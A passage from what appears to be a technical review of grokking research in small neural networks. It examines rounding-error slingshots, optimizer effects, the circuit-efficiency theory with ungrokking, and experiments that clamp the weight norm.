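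### Rounding error as the cause of the spikes

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, removed slingshots without changing epsilon or the optimizer. The spikes disappeared when they trained in 64-bit arithmetic, and also when they kept the weights in 32-bit and calculated only the loss in 64-bit. Nanda and colleagues had earlier produced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss.

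Liu, Cao and colleagues also cite *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) as finding that 64-bit precision reduces slingshots. But that paper only repeats a suggestion by Nanda and colleagues, and its own experiments used 32-bit arithmetic to save computation.

The proposed mechanism begins with softmax collapse, in which rounding sets the gradient on the correct logit to exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on all the logits of an example add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's weight vectors (one for each class) never moves. After collapse, only the small gradients on the wrong logits remain. Under gradient descent, the average weight vector W̄ then changes at each step by

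ΔW̄ = −(ηr/K) h̄,

where h̄ is the average feature vector, K is the number of classes, and r is the total probability that the network gives to wrong answers. The remaining gradient also pushes the features away from W̄. The two averages therefore grow in opposite directions, each speeding up the other, and the growth becomes exponential. This produces the rapid rise in the last layer's norm.

The growth is uneven across examples, and eventually some lose enough margin for the gradient on the correct logit to return. In the calculation by Liu, Cao and colleagues, the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, while Adam's running averages still reflect the earlier values. The predicted step is about 0.0004 per weight, which matches their measurement and is about 40 times the usual step at that stage. It is still smaller than the learning rate of 0.001, but so many weights move at once that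 the loss returns to the level of random guessing.

Two further interventions support this account. Subtracting the average from the logit gradients, so that they again add up to zero, eliminated the spikes. Liu, Cao and colleagues also replaced Adam with plain gradient descent once the training loss had reached exactly zero. They set the learning rate to 100,000, roughly the most by which Adam can multiply a gradient (η/ε). A spike came at about the same epoch as under Adam, but the network never recovered. So a very large step is enough to cause a spike, but the cycle repeats only if the optimizer can adapt afterward. The role of step size also explains the epsilon sweep, because raising ε to 10⁻⁵ lowers the maximum multiplier from 100,000 to 100.

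These results are evidence against curvature as the cause of the spikes. Thilak and colleagues observed peaks in curvature at the transitions, but the spikes could have produced those peaks by moving the network to a region of high loss. In a narrow network with spikes both early and late in training, 64-bit arithmetic removed only the late ones, and the early ones appear to come from curvature.

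### Whether the spikes help

Whether slingshots help a network generalize is a separate question from what causes them. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' modular-division run, test accuracy rose at every spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes push the network out of its current solution and let it find a flatter one that generalizes better. Prieto and colleagues suggest instead that slingshots help by moving the network away from full softmax collapse, so useful gradients return.

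Comparing test accuracy with and without 64-bit loss calculations, in the same transformer with the same epsilon, would be a much better test than the epsilon sweep. If the network stopped generalizing when the spikes disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the spikes had helped. If it still generalized, the spikes would not be necessary, but they might still help in 32-bit arithmetic by undoing the damage from rounding.

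Barron and colleagues made this kind of comparison using their corrected cross-entropy gradient, which removes the rounding error. The network repeatedly reached the 32-bit limit, spiked and recovered when trained with the standard calculation. With the correction, it passed the limit smoothly and grokked sooner on all five seeds. They conclude that whether the spikes seem to help or harm grokking depends on what controls the weight norm, and that when weight decay already controls the norm, the spikes only slow and harm grokking.

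Slingshots can also accompany fast generalization without causing it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, slingshots appeared in the two LayerNorm variants that generalized fastest. But Liu, Cao and colleagues found that LayerNorm just before the last layer makes slingshots start earlier, so LayerNorm could cause both the slingshots and the fast generalization.

### Predicting grokking from early oscillations

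Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for an early sign of grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer on half the pairs for addition modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, after filtering out its overall trend. Oscillation strength and test accuracy after 10,000 steps varied in a similar way across the combinations. Measuring these oscillations could save computation by identifying early the runs that are unlikely to generalize.

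The comparison does not show that the oscillations help, because learning rate and weight decay could affect both the early loss and later generalization. Notsawo and colleagues note that larger learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to grokking. A stronger test would add or suppress oscillations while keeping learning rate and weight decay fixed. Notsawo and colleagues also count any network that generalizes as having grokked, even without a delay, so their signal predicts generalization more than delay. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses the oscillation measure as a baseline and describes it as predicting whether grokking will occur, not when.

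The early oscillations may not be slingshots. In an example run, the network had only just fitted its training data by step 300, so its loss was probably still far too high to produce the rounding error that causes slingshots.

### Muon and gradient filtering

Some optimizers shorten the delay even though they aren't designed to produce slingshots. Muon averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and orthogonalizes the result, which makes the update about equally large in all of the matrix's main directions, including those with weak gradients. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared it with AdamW on several tasks, mostly modular arithmetic. The mean time to 95% test accuracy fell from 153 epochs with AdamW to 103 with Muon.

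Tveit and colleagues credited several features of Muon without testing them separately. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested them separately on addition modulo 97 by switching orthogonalization and a scaling factor on and off, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Optimizer | Steps to first reach 95% | Steps to stay above 95% | Largest singular value at grokking |
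|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 |

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch an input. Orthogonalization clearly accounts for Muon's advantage here, but Muon is not always faster. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first reached 95% slightly sooner than Muon. On subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850. Wang attributes this to the scaling factor and writes that the versions without it beat both optimizers. However, the version with standard orthogonalization took 6,230 steps, which is faster than full Muon but slower than AdamW.

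This ablation shows which part of the optimizer matters, but not what that part must change in the network. The smaller singular values fit the weight-norm explanation, but orthogonalization would tend to produce them anyway, because it limits how far each update can stretch a matrix. Networks trained with Muon also spread their embeddings over many frequencies, while those trained with AdamW concentrated theirs on a few, so the two optimizers may reach different solutions. If they do, Muon does more than speed up the process that AdamW follows.

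Gradient filtering raises the same problem. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, argue that the slowly changing part of the gradient leads to generalization and the fast-changing part to memorization. They amplify the slow part by adding a multiple of the average recent gradient, ḡ, to the current one:

ĝ = g + 5ḡ,

where ḡ covers the last 100 steps. They then pass ĝ to the usual optimizer. On multiplication modulo 97, this cut the time to 95% test accuracy from 39,890 steps to 2,940. Starting the filter only at step 500, after the network had fitted its data, cut it to 1,920. When they used the slow part alone from that point, training did not converge, so the slow part is not sufficient by itself.

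The filter also changes step sizes. It makes a perfectly steady gradient six times larger, while fluctuations that average out grow much less. Adam would cancel a uniform sixfold increase, but it does not cancel the growth of the steady part relative to the fluctuations, so the weights move further in consistent directions. Adding weak weight decay made grokking another 3.7 times faster, for a total speedup of about 50 times, though the same decay without the filter made training unstable.

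These speedups show that the length of the delay depends on more than the task and training data. Faster feature learning, a better-controlled norm or larger useful steps could each shorten the delay, so the speedups alone don't establish which obstacle the optimizer removed. Lee and colleagues also found that their filtered network finished about 16 times closer to its initial weights than the unfiltered one, so the filter changed the solution as well as the speed.

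## Changing dataset size and weight decay to test circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has already generalized will go back to memorizing if training continues on too few examples. Their experiments confirmed this, and on modular addition the network lost the same amount of test accuracy regardless of the strength of weight decay. This is good evidence that weight decay favors whichever solution needs the smaller norm to fit the training data. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, which divides the network into two circuits and doesn't explain why one of them is slow to learn.

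### Two circuits under weight decay

A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. The theory assumes that either a memorizing or a generalizing circuit can fit the training data, that the generalizing circuit needs less norm to produce the same logits, and that it takes longer to learn. Training minimizes

L(w) = L_CE(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. Larger logits keep lowering the first term, but the larger weights they require raise the second, which favors the circuit that needs less norm.

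Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which each circuit gives fixed answers with an adjustable strength s. A circuit adds s to the correct logit and has norm P · s^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1. They set κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the generalizing circuit and P = 2 for the memorizing one. The table uses these values to compare four ways of producing a correct logit of 10.

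| Logit from generalizing circuit | Logit from memorizing circuit | Total norm | Decay term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13.6 | 93λ |
| 5 | 5 | 8.5 | 37λ |
| 10 | 0 | 6.8 | 23λ |
| 8.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 21λ |

The cross-entropy on the training data is the same in every row, so their losses differ only in the decay term. The last row shows the best possible split. For κ = 1.2, the best ratio of the two strengths is the cube of the ratio of the norms, here 2³ = 8. If κ were 2 or more, the best solution would drop the memorizing circuit.

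In the simulation, each strength is the product of two trainable numbers. One of these starts at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and at 1 for the memorizing circuit, which makes the generalizing circuit grow slowly. The generalizing circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing circuit. With equal starting values there was no delay, and with P = 4 the generalizing circuit never grew. The three assumptions are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation doesn't show that real networks satisfy them.

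### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so the norm it needs for a given logit should grow with the dataset. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so it shouldn't need to change. With only a few examples, the memorizing circuit should be more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logit with a smaller norm. The two circuits are equally efficient at some larger dataset size, called the critical dataset size.

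In the simulation, lowering the memorizing circuit's P to 1 would make the best split equal, and lowering it to 0.5 would favor memorization eight to one. This ratio does not depend on the strength of weight decay, λ, so Varma and colleagues predicted that λ would affect how fast a network settles but not which circuit dominates in the end.

This prediction assumes that the same circuit is more efficient at every logit size, because λ affects how large the logits become. The simulation guarantees this by giving both circuits the same κ, but real circuits may have different values of κ.

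### Measuring efficiency

To measure each circuit separately, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Some networks were trained on completely random labels, which they could only memorize. Others were trained on large training sets with correct labels, and the researchers counted these as purely generalizing if more than 95% of the size of their logits came from the Fourier solution. The researchers varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, then compared networks that produced similar logits.

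The memorizing networks needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every size. Both results match the theory. Efficiency varied considerably between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

Comparing total norms gives limited evidence about efficiency, which also depends on the logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run that grokked ended with a norm between 13.1 and 26.7, and every memorizing run ended between 35.6 and 150. This agrees with the theory, but the memorizing networks may also have had larger logits.

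Truong, Truong and colleagues found the opposite order on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few of the input bits add up to an odd number. The squared weight norm ended 1.6 to 2 times higher than when the network fitted its training data, and there was no grokking delay. This fits the idea that a delay requires a high-norm memorizing solution. But the network also learned to generalize at least as quickly as it fitted the training data, so speed rather than efficiency could explain the missing delay.

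### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues call the return to memorization ungrokking. To produce it, they trained a network on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training it on a subset of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy was high after training on the larger subsets and close to zero after training on the smallest, with a sharp transition between them.

They repeated this with different weight decay strengths λ, and the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. The transition point was also independent of λ on most of nine other tasks, which involved modular arithmetic and permutations. The networks on those tasks were trained for only 100,000 further steps, which may have been too few for some to settle.

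The first phase used every pair, so the network had already trained on the pairs that later served as test data. A fall in test accuracy could therefore mean that it forgot stored answers rather than a general rule. Varma and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the correct logit into the part from the Fourier solution and the remainder. For networks with the same norm, the ratio of the two fell steadily as the dataset shrank, over six orders of magnitude in total. The split is imperfect because both circuits favor the same answers on the training data and the Fourier part can absorb some of the memorized part.

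### Semi-grokking and the starting point

Near the critical size, the two circuits might balance, leaving test accuracy at an intermediate level. Varma and colleagues call a late rise to such a level semi-grokking. They looked for it with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking, and one example reached 83% test accuracy.

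Many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that a more efficient generalizing circuit had formed, and guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more training. The six runs are therefore weak evidence of a lasting balance between circuits. The theory also didn't strictly require semi-grokking, since one circuit could have taken over completely.

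That run used only 12% of all pairs, so many reported failures to generalize may be due to short training. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had not generalized from 20% of the pairs after 40,000 steps. *When Data Falls Short* calls 25% a critical threshold, based on runs of at most 30,000 epochs. These figures show how much data a network needs to generalize within a given training time, not the dataset size at which the two circuits become equally efficient.

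The amount of data needed also depended on the initial weights. Networks with random initial weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, both should need the same amount. The networks that had already generalized also ended with a lower training loss, so the randomly initialized ones had settled on worse solutions. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

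The simulation can't reproduce both findings with one value of κ. When κ is below 2, one mixture of circuits is best, and training should reach it from any starting point. A network can get stuck with either circuit when κ is above 2, but no mixture is stable. The two findings are compatible only if the semi-grokking runs had not finished training, or if real circuits are more complicated than the simulated ones.

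### Why a reversal is a more specific test

Most interventions on grokking change the length of the delay, and several explanations often predict the same change. Ungrokking instead changes the final test accuracy. Before running the experiment, Varma and colleagues derived three predictions that it could have contradicted: test accuracy would fall, it would fall sharply around a certain dataset size, and the final accuracy would not depend on the weight decay λ.

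The other three explanations make no definite prediction about ungrokking. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning something new, is a less specific explanation because the experiment only removed examples and added nothing new to learn. The result also goes against the usual association between low norm and generalization because, if the theory is right, as an ungrokking network's test accuracy falls, it needs less norm to produce the same logits.

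But a simpler explanation, without two distinct circuits, could make the same predictions. In the analysis by Boursier and colleagues, a network that has fitted its data moves toward the solution with the smallest norm, and λ affects only how fast it moves. When examples are removed, more solutions fit the remaining data, and some of them may have a smaller norm but fail on the removed pairs. Ungrokking is therefore stronger evidence for a preference for low norm than for competition between two circuits.

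*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers another alternative, in which the training data determine which solutions attract the weights. With too little data, the weights converge to memorizing solutions. Near the transition, small learning rates led to generalizing solutions more often, which the paper explains by saying that large steps can carry the weights out of the region that leads to generalizing solutions. Relative efficiency alone doesn't predict this effect of learning rate. Repeating the ungrokking runs at several learning rates would help distinguish the two accounts.

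### How far the outcome is independent of weight decay

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that λ doesn't affect the outcome. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Nearly all the networks with λ ≥ 1 grokked within 150,000 steps, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable when λ is below about 1.

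However, many networks below that value did grok, and the rest may only have needed more time. Varma and colleagues make their claim about networks that have finished training, so a sweep with a fixed number of steps can't refute it.

Very strong decay can change the outcome. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), a network trained at λ = 20 with 35% of its labels corrupted first reached 100% test accuracy, then collapsed to random guessing on both training and test data. Only networks that had grokked, not memorizing ones, collapsed this way. The paper suggests that the gradients supporting the generalizing solution weaken faster as the weights shrink. The independence from λ can therefore hold only over a limited range, even if efficiency determines the outcome within that range.

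*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) instead removed weight decay after a network had generalized on a bracket-matching task, and the network stayed accurate. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the weights after grokking rather than driving generalization. But the experiment shows only that the network could keep its solution without decay, and doesn't test whether it could have found that solution without decay.

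### Random labels as a stand-in for memorization

The efficiency measurements assume that memorizing random labels takes about as much weight norm as memorizing real answers. Real addition is easier to memorize because a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network can store one answer for both. With completely random labels, the network has to store two answers, which may make memorization look less efficient than it is. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, avoided this in their memorization tests by giving both orders the same random label.

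The two circuits may also be hard to separate. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Memorized errors badly distorted the networks' outputs, but test accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency of each hidden unit.

This supports the idea that both kinds of solution can exist in one network. But selecting whole neurons recovered much less of the rule, so the two solutions share neurons. The simulation's assumption that each circuit has its own norm is therefore doubtful. Liu and Lu also found that networks learned wrong labels faster than correct ones at first, so random labels may be misleading about learning speed too.

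In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used random labels to test the assumption about speed. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division and separately measured how long each width took to fit an equally large set of random labels. Small models generalized faster than they could memorize and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. As models grew, memorization sped up more than generalization did. Models began to grok consistently near the size at which the two times were equal.

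Ranking ten primes by this crossing gave almost the same order as ranking them by the model size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. This supports the claim that grokking requires memorization to be faster than generalization. But width may affect more than these two speeds, and the time to generalize includes any interference from memorization. The experiment also doesn't test circuit efficiency.

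### Runs without weight decay and late collapses

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a regularizing effect of its own, which would explain grokking without weight decay. They expect the speed of the transition to depend on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay, but they didn't test it.

A rising norm alone doesn't refute this idea, since the logits may rise even faster. The squared-error runs by Kumar and colleagues and by Gromov are harder to explain this way, because squared error gives the outputs fixed targets. If the norm rises while the outputs stay about the same size, the network has become less efficient.

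Test accuracy can also collapse when the dataset stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* continued training an MNIST network without weight decay for about 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The paper distinguishes this from ungrokking and notes that the theory assumes weight decay, which this experiment did not use. Adding weight decay reduced the collapse.

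*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a similar late collapse that depends on weight decay. Collapses under nonzero decay challenge the theory more directly, because the relative efficiency of the circuits should change only when the dataset changes.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

Huang and colleagues extended the theory to model size. On addition modulo 113, a transformer of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. They conclude that the critical dataset size falls as models grow. Larger models can also memorize more, so a small model may be unable to memorize all its data. Some of these small models first memorized part of the training set, then improved on training and test data together while their weight norm rose. Generalizing directly lowered their training loss, so training could favor it without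 weight decay.

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models needed more data. They rescaled the initial weights and the weight decay to produce grokking, and they studied text instead of arithmetic, so the disagreement could come from the task or the training setup. Neither study used Varma and colleagues' method to measure efficiency at different model sizes.

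In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) accept the circuit efficiency explanation but dispute that dataset size is the critical quantity. They trained transformers on simple facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born, and on conclusions that combine two facts. The transformers generalized faster when the training data had more conclusions per fact. Enlarging the dataset while keeping this ratio fixed hardly changed the speed of generalizing relative to fitting the training data.

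With N facts and nine conclusions per fact, a memorizing circuit stores 10N items. A generalizing circuit stores at most 2N, since it needs each fact once for the first step and may need it again for the second. Increasing N therefore doesn't change the five-to-one advantage. Dataset size does matter in modular addition with a fixed modulus, because the generalizing solution stays the same size as training pairs are added. So not every task has a critical dataset size, but the efficiency argument still holds.

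He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that a late rise in test accuracy is not enough to establish that the expected generalizing circuit has replaced a memorizing one. They trained transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer on a similar task. In ordinary training, networks that generalized late identified the intermediate person or object before giving the answer. When they added certain extra examples, the network still generalized late but skipped this step, and it was worse at combining new facts with old ones.

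## Holding the weight norm at chosen levels during training

Two groups held the weight norm constant during training and drew opposite conclusions. Lyle and colleagues mainly changed the learning rate at a fixed norm, and concluded that grokking depends on the effective learning rate and not on the norm itself. Truong and colleagues mainly changed the norm, and concluded that it sets the length of the delay before generalization. The two sets of measurements are compatible because the experiments varied different quantities. In networks without normalization layers, a larger norm causes a much longer delay. With cross-entropy loss, most of that effect seems to come from the larger logits that larger weights produce.

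### What the effective learning rate measures

A step of a given size changes a network less when its weights are large. This is easiest to quantify for a scale-invariant network, whose output does not change when a positive number c multiplies all its weights:

f(cw) = f(w).

Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at cw is c times smaller than at w. Plain gradient descent therefore takes steps c times smaller. Because the weights are c times larger, these steps are c² times smaller relative to the weights. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so they are only c times smaller relative to the weights. This is why Lyle and colleagues define the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖² for gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for Adam. Doubling the norm has the same effect as dividing η by four under gradient descent and by two under Adam.

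The equivalence is exact only for scale-invariant networks, because in others the norm also affects the size of the outputs.

### Changing the learning rate at a constant norm

Lyle and colleagues trained their transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, for a million steps. They swept the learning rate and weight decay twice, once with the weight norm free to change and once with the weights periodically rescaled to their initial norm. Almost all the networks fitted the training data within about 1,000 steps. The rescaled networks then generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, whereas the others did so only with strong weight decay. When the norm was free, the learning rate mattered more than weight decay.

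The sweep does not establish that the higher effective learning rate caused the fast generalization. Rescaling stops the weights from growing, which keeps the effective learning rate higher but also keeps the logits smaller, so the weight-norm explanation predicts fast generalization too. The strong effect of the learning rate is also ambiguous, because a higher η would have shrunk the weights faster if the weight decay was decoupled, as in AdamW.

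The same rescaling prevented generalization when Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm. They explain that LayerNorm made the inputs to attention much larger, so attention concentrated on few positions and became hard to train. A network whose weight norm can change can compensate by shrinking the matrices that determine where attention goes, but a rescaled network cannot. Generalization returned when they used what they call scale decay, which applies weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters. Singh and colleagues likewise found that normalizing the queries and keys prevented generalization. A high effective learning rate is therefore not sufficient for generalization.

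Their best evidence comes from triggering grokking late in training. They trained networks with LayerNorm, scale decay and a constant weight norm, starting at a learning rate too low for generalization. They then raised the learning rate after a chosen number of steps, which was several hundred thousand in some runs. Raising it to 0.01 changed which hidden units were active on the training data, and the networks generalized. When they raised it to 0.001, the active units stayed the same and the networks did not generalize. The weight norm was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

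With decoupled decay, however, the higher learning rate may also have sped up the scale decay, which these networks needed to generalize. Lowering the decay strength in inverse proportion to η would show whether larger steps alone are enough.

### Changing the norm at a constant learning rate

Truong and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 59, using cross-entropy loss on 40% of the input pairs. The network looks up a vector for each input number, passes both vectors through one hidden layer, and outputs logits. They used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. Networks trained without a fixed weight norm reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of about 54.6.

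In the clamped runs, Truong and colleagues held the norm at ρ times this value by rescaling the weights after every step, which also canceled weight decay. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds.

| ρ | Norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
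| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a 53% larger norm made generalization 19 times slower. Truong and colleagues describe the effect of the learning rate as about twofold. In the table, increasing the learning rate eightfold made generalization 1.7 to 3.2 times faster, with smaller gains at higher norms.

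In a finer sweep at η = 0.001, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to e^(7.6ρ) between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.25, so raising ρ by 0.1 about doubled it. Four moduli between 41 and 71 gave similar coefficients of ρ, from 7.1 to 7.9.

The exponential fit is less reliable at both ends of the range of ρ. At ρ = 1.30, networks generalized sooner than it predicts, taking about 70% of the predicted time for p = 59 and 39% for p = 41. With p = 31 and ρ = 0.85, they did not generalize within the allotted steps, probably because the norm was too small for the task. The exponential also only describes the data, since Truong and colleagues do not derive it from a theory of training.

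Repeated rescaling could itself disrupt training, but two controls make this unlikely. Truong and colleagues found that clamping at ρ = 1.00 caused essentially no delay compared with free training. In a follow-up by the same lead author, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, copied networks at step 800, after they had fitted the training data, and continued each copy differently. For p = 59, the median numbers of further steps to generalization were:

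| Treatment after step 800 | Further steps |
|---|---|
| Norm held 13% below its current value | 1,525 |
| Norm free to fall | 4,225 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 |
| Norm held 15% above its current value | 24,162 |

The three clamped copies received the same rescaling after every step and differed only in their chosen norm. The order was the same for all 12 seeds.

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026) independently reports a sweep that clamped the weight norm at values from 35 to 70, with three seeds at each. Generalization was fastest at a norm of about 45. A repeat of the sweep added a training signal that encouraged the network to represent the task's structure. The added signal did not speed up generalization at the best norm, but it made the delay less sensitive to the choice of norm. The steepness of the delay law therefore depends on the training signal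 as well as the network.

### Whether the clamp differs from changing weight decay

Clamping the norm at a low value speeds up generalization, but so does stronger weight decay. To compare the two, Truong and colleagues trained networks without clamping at weight decay λ between 1 and 8 and recorded the norm and time at which each generalized. The low-norm clamped runs fell on the same curve of norm against time, so the researchers do not claim that a low norm has a separate effect.

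They argue that no setting of weight decay produces the slow runs at high norms (63 to 71). But their sweep for this comparison did not include weak decay. Elsewhere, they report that networks trained with λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63. By the 1/λ law, such networks should take around 13,000 steps, close to the 13,426 steps of the runs clamped at nearly the same norm. The high-norm runs may therefore resemble ordinary runs with weak decay.

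The clamp still works as a causal test. Differences in decay could not have caused the differences in delay, because the clamped runs all used λ = 1 and the clamp canceled its effect. If the two kinds of run do match, weak decay may slow grokking largely because it leaves the norm high for longer.

### Why rescaling the weights once does little

Truong and colleagues also rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value at generalization, and then let training continue freely. The median time to generalize stayed within about 15% of the untreated runs' median, but holding the norm constant changed the time 7.3-fold over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15. Shrinking only the embedding, the hidden layer or the output layer by 20% changed the time by about 3%.

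After a single rescaling, the norm soon drifts back because weight decay and the optimizer's steps balance at a particular norm. If weight decay determines how fast this happens, a deviation in the squared norm shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1, this is about 500 steps, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 that these networks need to generalize.

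In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. They multiplied all its weights by 0.9 as soon as it had fitted the training data. The median delay rose by 80 steps (confidence interval −353 to +419). With only three seeds, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 30%.

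*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) rescaled one network's weights to match the norm of a second network's, without changing their direction. This had a modest effect, moving the delay toward the second network's in 9 of 10 pairs on addition and all 10 on multiplication, but falling well short of matching it. The effect disappeared when the rescaling covered only one group of layers.

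Truong and colleagues also found that starting a network at a low norm did not speed up grokking, because the norm returned to its usual path. A low starting norm alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fast generalization in Omnigrok's constant-norm run.

### How a short run makes a delay look like prevention

In their first-passage study, Truong and colleagues also trained transformers until each had fitted its training data, then immediately either froze its norm or removed weight decay, with three seeds for each treatment. None of these six networks generalized within 30,000 steps, while all three untreated networks generalized after roughly 2,000 to 4,000. They concluded that weight decay has to shrink the norm before grokking can happen.

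The frozen norm was about 109, whereas the untreated networks generalized at around 48 to 50, so ρ was about 2.2, far above the clamp values in the later study. If the exponential law held that far, the delay would be thousands of times longer than usual. The law may well not hold there, especially in a different network, but the calculation shows that 30,000 steps were too few to distinguish a long delay from prevention. Removing weight decay has the same problem, because the norm then grew even larger.

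In the untreated networks, the weight vector had turned about 47° from its direction at the end of memorization by the time test accuracy jumped. In the six treated networks, the turning leveled off at only about 12°. This is some evidence that the treatment prevented the jump rather than delaying it, though a plateau within 30,000 steps does not rule out a later change.

The later clamp experiments include two cases where generalization seemed to be prevented but was only delayed. At ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.001, none of the fully connected networks had generalized by step 20,000, but at least 12 of 16 had by step 30,000. At ρ = 1.15, a transformer without LayerNorm seemed unable to generalize after 30,000 steps, but with longer training the median run generalized after about 74,000.

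However, Truong later found that rounding error had affected the results at high norms. At ρ = 1.25, networks generalized after about 25,400 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, with softmax collapse on 31% of the training examples, but had not generalized after 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic. At ρ = 1.15, no collapse occurred, and networks generalized after similar numbers of steps at both precisions (about 12,750 and 12,160).

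The medians at ρ = 1.30 are therefore doubtful, as is the apparent slowing of the delay's exponential growth there. Extrapolating from ρ = 1.15 gives about 27,000 steps at ρ = 1.25, so without rounding error the delay may grow faster than exponentially, or generalization may really stop. In this network, the evidence that generalization is delayed rather than prevented is solid only up to about ρ = 1.15.

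Rounding error sped up generalization, which is surprising because softmax collapse stopped it in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. Rounding may have triggered slingshots, which may help a stuck network. Checking the training loss for spikes at ρ = 1.25 would test this.

### Why the effective learning rate cannot explain the clamp results

A larger norm lowers the effective learning rate, so Lyle and colleagues' explanation also predicts a longer delay at a higher norm, but the predicted increase is much too small. From ρ = 0.85 to ρ = 1.30, the norm rises by a factor of 1.53, so the effective learning rate under Adam falls by the same factor. Even if the delay were inversely proportional to the effective learning rate, generalization would be only 1.53 times slower, whereas it was 19 times slower.

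The table of clamp results allows a more direct comparison, which Truong and colleagues do not make. A network with ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times higher than one with ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001, but it took 11 times as long to generalize. The results at ρ = 1.30 are doubtful, but the conclusion holds without them. A network with ρ = 1.15 and η = 0.008 has an effective learning rate about six times higher than the same ρ = 0.85 network, and it still took five times as long to generalize.

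This is consistent with Lyle and colleagues' measurements, since a higher learning rate at a fixed norm also made generalization faster in the clamp experiments. But it contradicts their stronger conclusion that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, at least in networks whose outputs grow with their weights.

### Separating the norm from the logits

The clamped network passes each input through three weight matrices. If the logits grow with the cube of the norm, raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 makes them about 3.6 times larger. The clamp alone can't show whether the larger norm or the larger logits cause the delay.

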